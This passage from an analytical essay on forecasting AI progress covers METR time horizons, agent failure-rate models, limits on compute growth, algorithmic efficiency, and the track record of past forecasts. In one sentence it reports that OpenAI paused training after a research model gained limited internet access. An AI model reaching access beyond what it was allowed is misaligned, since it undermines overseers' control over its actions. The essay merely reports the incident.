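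They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same trend. If 1,000-hour tasks were hardly more difficult than 100-hour tasks, horizons could grow from 100 to 1,000 hours in a few months with little real progress. If the longer tasks were much more difficult, horizons could seem to stall while models kept improving.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore work much like a capability index with hours on its axis. If so, Lewis's doubts about equal units would apply to it.

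### A constant chance of failure

A process model would need to explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. One reason to expect this is that a long task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. Forethought's version of the essay compares it to radioactive decay, in which an atom has the same chance of decaying at every moment. The probability of success is then

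p = 2^(−t/h)

and the time horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 2-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of 2-hour tasks, 25% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 39-minute tasks.

METR's formula needs two constants for each model, but Ord's needs only h. Researchers might be able to predict h by measuring how often an agent makes a fatal mistake in a single step, which would bring time horizons closer to the engineer's account of the spring.

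Under the constant-rate account, Opus 4.6's half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. METR's curve puts that horizon at about 70 minutes, and other reasonable curves roughly double it, which is still well short of the prediction. The model fails on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the rate probably isn't constant. The failure rate, or hazard rate, seemed to fall as a task went on. The evidence came from a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

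p = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a κ below 1 gives a declining rate. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Fergus Hamilton found a κ of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With a κ of 0.6, an agent would succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate.

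Zhao shows that this evidence can't establish a declining failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its overall success rate is 55% on 1-hour tasks, 38% on 2-hour tasks and 31% on 3-hour tasks. Each additional hour reduces the success rate by a smaller proportion: 45% for the first, 29% for the second and 21% for the third. The failure rate seems to fall only because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier group.

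Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 1-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a 2-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new run, so two 1-hour runs should be as hard as one run of more than 2 hours. If the rate rises, they should be as hard as one run of less than 2 hours. The test works even when some tasks are much riskier than others, provided that the mix of risks is the same at every length.

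Zhao found that METR's data did not clearly show a declining rate for any model. In the older data, the rate appeared to rise for the five most capable models. That result held when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, the main analysis gave a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but the rise was not clear for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

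A rising rate could mean that an agent's mistakes accumulate and make later steps harder, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao says researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. No one has tested a mechanism yet, although this experiment seems quite feasible.

The disagreement has little effect on the 50% horizon, but it matters for anything that needs high reliability. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under Ord's formula and about 20 seconds if METR's curve is extended that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

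### Benchmark tasks and real work

A horizon on test tasks may be much longer than the horizon on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. Comparing the same models at an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon expected from METR's benchmark at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, 2026, the expected horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam gives this as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

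Naam estimated the expected horizons by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style horizon, rather than using METR's measurements. The first objection Naam answers is that the index may be the wrong measure. This is a serious weakness, because the conversion produces horizons at lengths where METR considered its own measurements unreliable. But the conversion probably doesn't account for the whole gap. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as Opus 4.6's, it should complete tasks of almost 4 hours 80% of the time. That is still about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure, if that figure is for a similar model.

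Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the gap is larger for the best available models, but not why it is more than thirtyfold when Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's models with their own expected horizons.

Impossible tasks could explain more of the gap. Employees sometimes give an AI system a task that nobody could complete, for example because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, this would reduce the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7, a tenfold drop without any difference in ability.

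METR gives further reasons to expect a gap. It times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows a project well may be much faster. If an experienced employee needs one hour for work that takes a newcomer five, the same AI's horizon is one-fifth as long when measured by the employee's time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. Together, these effects could produce a gap as large as Naam's, though nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

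Shorter horizons in the workplace would not necessarily affect the trend. If workplace horizons were always one-fortieth of benchmark horizons, both would double at the same rate, and workplace horizons would lag by 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. But that trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, which is easy to miss in noisy data. A year or two of internal figures would be much better evidence, and would show whether the 19-month lag is realistic.

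Even on tests, the relation between how long a task takes people and whether AI can do it varies by field. METR has found exponential growth outside software too, but the time horizons differ greatly between fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on video understanding, the time a task took people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. A single doubling time for all intellectual work would therefore be misleading.

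### Horizons and the five tests

Researchers can independently test one part of time horizons, the length of the tasks. The only explanation for the relation between task length and success is disputed, and the model includes no explanation for why time horizons grow. METR's trend line depends only on release date, so it cannot predict the effect of limiting computing power.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute and time horizons had both grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. According to the post, horizons have grown by about a factor of 10 a year since 2024, but the growth of compute has not sped up to match. A forecaster who assumed that the two would keep growing together would have been wrong within a few years.

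The trend also doesn't show where it will end. METR can say where its tasks stop giving reliable measurements, but the 16-hour limit applied to the tasks, not to AI systems. METR's larger task set moved that limit without showing how much further horizons can grow.

Time horizons have kept growing since METR published its trend, but faster than the trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. At a doubling every 7 months, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about 3.3 hours, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even the lowest figure in METR's checks, 5 hours and 9 minutes, is above the forecast. The error bars on a doubling time account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for the chance that developers will find a faster way to improve their models.

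Time horizons are more closely related than loss to the abilities that could make AI dangerous, since a system that can complete long technical projects could also attempt harmful ones. But they are mainly measured on self-contained computer tasks with a clear goal and no opponent. A model with a time horizon of one work year might still fail at a year-long project that other people try to stop, and METR's tasks provide almost no data on that.

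## Why does computing power keep growing, and what could stop it?

All the trends described so far come from years in which AI developers rapidly increased their use of computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If this continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly factor is 4 to 6, which compounds over five years to between about 1,000 and 7,800 times as much compute.

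The recent part of this trend is the least certain, because companies now disclose little about their training runs. The largest known run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Sales of AI chips are easier to track. In 2023 the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

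Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because a single training run uses only a small share of installed capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put that share at about 2.5%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 100% in a little over five years. The present trend therefore has to slow by the early 2030s unless chip production speeds up again.

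### Spending and better chips

The compute in a training run equals the money a developer spends on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is close to the measured factor of 5. A similar sum works for chip sales. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI:

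1.70 × 1.49 = 2.5

The second match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings, and chips are bought by other companies as well. But in both calculations, most of the growth comes from spending. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the present rate, training compute would grow by a factor of only 1.49 a year.

Breaking the trend down like this is more useful than plotting it against the date, because researchers can measure each part separately and estimate the limits of some parts in advance.

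### How long can a training run last?

Since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects this to end for economic reasons. A developer who fixes the chips and methods at the start of a run misses any improvements that arrive during it. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer needs the model by a certain date. If the run starts L years earlier, its useful compute is proportional to

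L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run performs more operations, but with older technology than a run that starts later. The best length in years is 1/g, where g is the combined annual growth rate of methods and chips, compounded continuously. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. On the present trend, training runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

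Like the engineer's limit for the spring, this limit comes from other measurements rather than from watching the trend end. But it depends heavily on how fast methods improve, and if they improve tenfold a year, the best length for a run falls below five months. *AI in 2030* also mentions reports that leading runs had already settled at around two months. If so, this source of growth may be gone.

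### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that the physical constraints would allow by 2030. The last column compares these estimates with the Grok 4 run.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
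| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips, and judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is 5,000 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times more energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. If runs didn't get longer, the same training would need about 17 gigawatts, close to what all American data centers were using in 2024. The limits on power and run length therefore can't be assessed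 separately.

The largest data center now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest will have the capacity of about 5.2 million H100s by January 2028, but the largest site known to be planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. This gap is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may announce other sites and developers can split a training run across several.

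### The financial ceiling

Money may run short before power does. The five cloud companies' capital spending has grown by 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23% a year. On Epoch AI's fitted trends, spending overtakes operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep increasing their spending. They remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its lifetime.

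Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting the large cloud companies' spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay nearly flat until 2030. If spending does flatten, nearly all further growth in the computing power they buy would have to come from better chips. But the analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

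Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the labs' share of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, but only for a few years. After that, fourfold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to greatly accelerate economic growth.

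Large projects also take longer. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| Up to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
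| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Investors want to see returns before they commit ten times as much money, and waiting for those returns delays each increase. In a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved this to about 2035. The expected slowdown is not yet obvious in spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

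There are good reasons to expect growth in computing power to slow within a few years, though nobody can say exactly when. Almost all of these reasons concern what people will pay for, and investors could become more or less willing to fund that growth.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a residual

Developers also find ways to get more out of the same compute. If a result that once took 300 units of compute now takes 100, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

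Researchers usually infer progress in methods instead of measuring it. They collect models from different years, use a scaling law to estimate how much improvement the extra compute and data should have produced, and credit the rest to better methods. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the economic growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital, which they call the Solow residual. A residual also contains whatever the researchers omitted or measured badly, such as better data or a wrong guess about a secret training run.

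A more direct method is to look for newer models that use less compute to match an older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this using estimates of model capability, but has too few models to test whether the gains differ between small and large amounts of compute.

The estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures of 3 times a year for pretraining and between 3.5 and 10 times a year for all stages of training. Compounded over four years, 3.5 times a year gives a gain of about 150 times, while 10 times a year gives a gain of 10,000 times.

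### Gains that depend on scale

The best-known estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested improved it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the total was under 100.

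They found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. The Transformer's advantage keeps growing because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 budget on the trend for notable models, the measurements imply a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the Transformer and the 2022 rule for balancing model size and data, both of which matter more at larger scale.

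This means that measured efficiency can rise without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern design but get larger each year. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency grows by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it is always twice as high and does not grow at all. The 63% assumes that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the advantage over the LSTM, f, grows roughly as

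f ∝ C^0.35

where C is compute. If C stops growing, so does f.

Many forecasts multiply compute growth by efficiency growth and treat the two as independent. Suppose efficiency now triples every year, and compute growth falls from a factor of 5 to 1.5. The last row below assumes that 88% of the efficiency gain depends on compute and slows with it.

| Assumption | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Combined growth | Time for a tenfold gain |
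|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 months |
| Compute slows, efficiency doesn't | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 months |
| Compute slows, and most efficiency gains with it | 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.2 | 35 months |

The last row is only an illustration, because the 88% describes progress up to 2023 and may not hold for later methods. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han found that data was the larger source of recent gains. The 88% also relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the smallest model in the Chinchilla study. Changing the gap between the two designs' exponents by 25% still left most of the gain dependent on scale. Ho and colleagues, however, had let the exponents change in some of their fits and found the effect negligible.

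Still, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a good reason not to treat efficiency as an independent trend that would continue if compute growth slowed. Slower compute growth could also reduce the number of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

### The Lucas critique

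In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a reliable statistical relation can fail when a government bases policy on it. The usual example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. A simple version is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in percent. While people expect 2%, a year of 4% inflation lowers unemployment to 4%. A government that saw this in past data might decide to keep inflation at 4%. But people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5%. The data were accurate, but they came from a time when people had no reason to expect higher inflation.

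This is a special case of Woodward's point that a correlation may not survive an intervention. Here the relation breaks because people respond to the new policy, and developers, investors and governments can respond in the same way.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small example of how safety concerns can interrupt the growth of computing power used for training. According to the company's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-day halt leaves it only about 5% lower than it would have been. But the trend comes from years in which developers did not stop for safety reasons. If more capable models cause more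 serious incidents, and companies respond with longer pauses, the trend will slow. Chips keep arriving during a pause, though, so a developer can make up some of the lost time afterward.

OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss could have a larger effect. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes companies can agree on such limits, and that a METR employee, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for them than compute because it also reflects efficiency gains. But the past relation between loss and capability comes from companies that were free to lower their loss. Under a limit, they would have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's Kaplan has objected. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 at almost constant loss show how much capability companies could still add this way. A limit might still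 slow progress, but nobody could use the past relation to predict by how much.

Export controls also make computing power harder to forecast. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a forecaster can no longer assume that Chinese companies get as much computing power for their money as American ones. A large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. We can't tell from one site how much of that gap the controls caused, because companies in the two countries also invest different amounts. Chinese companies can also respond to the controls by making chips, renting them abroad or learning to train with fewer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow efficiency gains, but a shortage could also speed them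 up by pushing researchers toward more efficient methods they had ignored while chips were plentiful.

### Compute growth as an emissions scenario

A compute trend has more in common with an emissions scenario than with the physics in a climate model. Both describe an input that people control. Climate researchers often calculate emissions by multiplying population, income per person, energy per unit of income and carbon per unit of energy, much as compute is the product of spending and performance per dollar. Neither calculation reveals what people will choose. A forecaster can instead state several possible paths, as climate modelers do:

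| Scenario | Growth a year | Training compute after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 5 | 625 times today's |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 39 times |
| Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | 1.49 | 5 times |

This is a better use of the trend than forecasting a single date. Sarma and colleagues likewise ask forecasters to show how AI progress would change under different investment and policy choices. A government could then compare projected progress with and without a given policy.

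The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is in one important way. Once climate scientists have chosen an emissions path, they can calculate the warming with physics that they have tested independently. AI forecasters can choose a compute path as their scenario, but they still have to rely on fitted curves to predict loss from compute and abilities from loss.

AI progress also affects the growth of compute more than warming affects emissions. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company has since bought much more computing power. AI systems may also speed up the research that makes compute more effective. Warming affects emissions too, for example by prompting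 governments to cut them, but a climate modeler can usually set the emissions path first and compute the warming afterward. An AI forecaster who sets the compute path first could miss much of what makes growth speed up or stall.

Compute scenarios also diverge much faster than emissions scenarios. Power stations and cars last for decades, so emissions rarely change severalfold in a few years. The compute scenarios in the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 11 after two years.

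## How accurate have trend forecasts been?

Someone who can't explain a trend can still check how often forecasts based on similar trends have been wrong. A life insurer doesn't know what a particular 40-year-old customer will die of, but it can use records of many other 40-year-olds to estimate the chance that this one will die within a year. Similarly, if many technologies have improved in much the same way, past forecasting errors could provide error bars for forecasts of a new one, even if nobody understands why it improves.

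### Hindcasts of other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The data were yearly costs and production figures covering 10 to 39 years for each technology. Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind. A more complicated formula that combined the two fit past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

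Wright's law and Moore's law forecast almost equally well because production also grew roughly exponentially for nearly every technology. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. But the laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law is causal, a government that buys more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law the purchases don't affect the price. We can't tell from forecasting accuracy which law is right unless production departs from its trend. The same problem affects AI, where spending, computing power and capability have all risen together.

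Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and that the effects of shocks are permanent. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks.
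- m is the number of yearly changes in the record used to make it.
- K is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured in natural logarithms.

The τ inside the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K from a short record.

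Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using only five yearly changes for each forecast. The data allowed 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that covered 20 years or less. Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this, a single probability distribution described the errors for all the technologies fairly well. They then estimated, for example, that solar panels had about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

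### Error bars for a record as short as AI's

METR's time horizons go back to 2019, which gives seven yearly changes. Suppose horizons double every 7 months and K is 0.6, so a typical shock multiplies or divides the horizon by 1.8. The last column shows the errors for a technology with the same K but a 33-year record, the length Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels.

| Years ahead | Typical error with a 7-year record | The same error in time | Typical error with a 33-year record |
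|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2.2 | 8 months | Factor of 1.9 |
| 2 | Factor of 3.2 | 12 months | Factor of 2.5 |
| 5 | Factor of 8.6 | 22 months | Factor of 4.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 37 | 37 months | Factor of 9.4 |

The squared errors in the real data were twice as large, which would raise the five-year error from a factor of 8.6 to a factor of 21.

The value of K is a guess. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Two curves they fitted to this pattern give a K of 0.57 or 0.92 for something improving as fast as time horizons, but none of the technologies they studied improved that fast.

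Testing more models between the first and last would improve the estimate of K but not of the rate, because this method estimates the rate from only the first and last points of the record. *WeirdML Time Horizons* fits a trend to ten models released from June 2023 to February 2026 and gets a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. The interval is narrow, but the record covers less than three years, which is too short for the formula to give an answer with yearly steps.

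Fast growth makes forecasts of dates look better than forecasts of levels. At this growth rate, an error of a factor of 8.6 in the level is equivalent to an error of 22 months in the date a given horizon is reached.

All of this assumes that AI capability behaves like the costs in the database, which contains no measure of AI capability. Farmer and Lafond studied only costs because they could compare them across technologies. Even so, they worried about changing units. A kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1960, but televisions have changed. A time horizon measured on a changing set of tasks has a similar problem.

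### Benchmark forecasts

AI forecasts have a shorter record, and much of it consists of human judgments that drew on trends without following them exactly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt published professional forecasters' predictions for the benchmarks MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects). Both scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) gave less than a 10% chance to the results AI systems reached on each test by 2025.

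Forecasters did better with a later set of tests. At the end of 2024, 421 people took a survey about the coming year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
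| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. For Cybench, Epoch AI read a few dozen people's explanations of their forecasts and found that some had ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard. They would probably have done better by extending the trend.

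But a new benchmark may have no trend to extrapolate. The best score on MATH was about 7% when Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, is a more extreme case. When it came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed a special test setup. With the standard setup, it scored about 70%.

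The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model keeps between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compressed that reasoning when it grew long.

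Going from under 1% to 70% in eight months is still extremely fast. But a forecast of 80% by November would have been right with one harness and wrong with the other. Forecasts of benchmark scores have to specify the test setup in advance to be graded fairly.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI could be developed, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI. She then extrapolated trends in algorithms, computing prices and spending to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute. The report's median date was around 2050. In a 2022 update, she moved her own median to about 2040.

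We can't check the forecast date yet, but we can check some of the assumptions behind it. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years reduces the required compute by a factor of 4 in five years. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of three times a year for pretraining, which reduces it by a factor of 243 over the same period. The report's assumption therefore underestimated the reduction by a factor of about 60, and this error alone would make the forecast date too late.

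An error like this is easier to find because the forecast had separate parts, much as climate scientists could separate errors in emissions from errors in physics. But even with the rate of algorithmic progress corrected, comparing AI with the brain may still give the wrong target.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many dated predictions. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable ones ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

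The 65% depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about compute, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category instead. Time horizons are also hard to grade because the group's published graph contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the speed of a trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the one in the graph.

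A later grading by the same group, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It leaves out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase does not prove that progress sped up.

The authors are grading their own work, although they publish the individual predictions for others to check. The scenario was also faster than some of them expected. One author, Eli Lifland, says his median date for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario could therefore be close to what he expected.

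### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. The record was then just under 5 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she went higher in case the recent speedup was real.

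In February, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also questioned whether the measure would still make sense by then, because people can usually divide months-long projects into shorter tasks.

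Her correction may have gone too far. In November, METR reported that the best models had a time horizon of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above her January median and about equal to her upper figure, but less than half her March guess. A horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 32 hours after ten more months if it doubled every 7 months, and to 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

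Such forecasts are becoming harder to grade. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The test itself couldn't rule out a much larger advance, so it provides little evidence that the trend held.

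### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters of AI capability have rarely been wrong about the direction of change. Most of their errors were in the rate, which also made their dates for particular events wrong. The forecasts for the MATH benchmark, for example, missed a sudden rise from a very low score.

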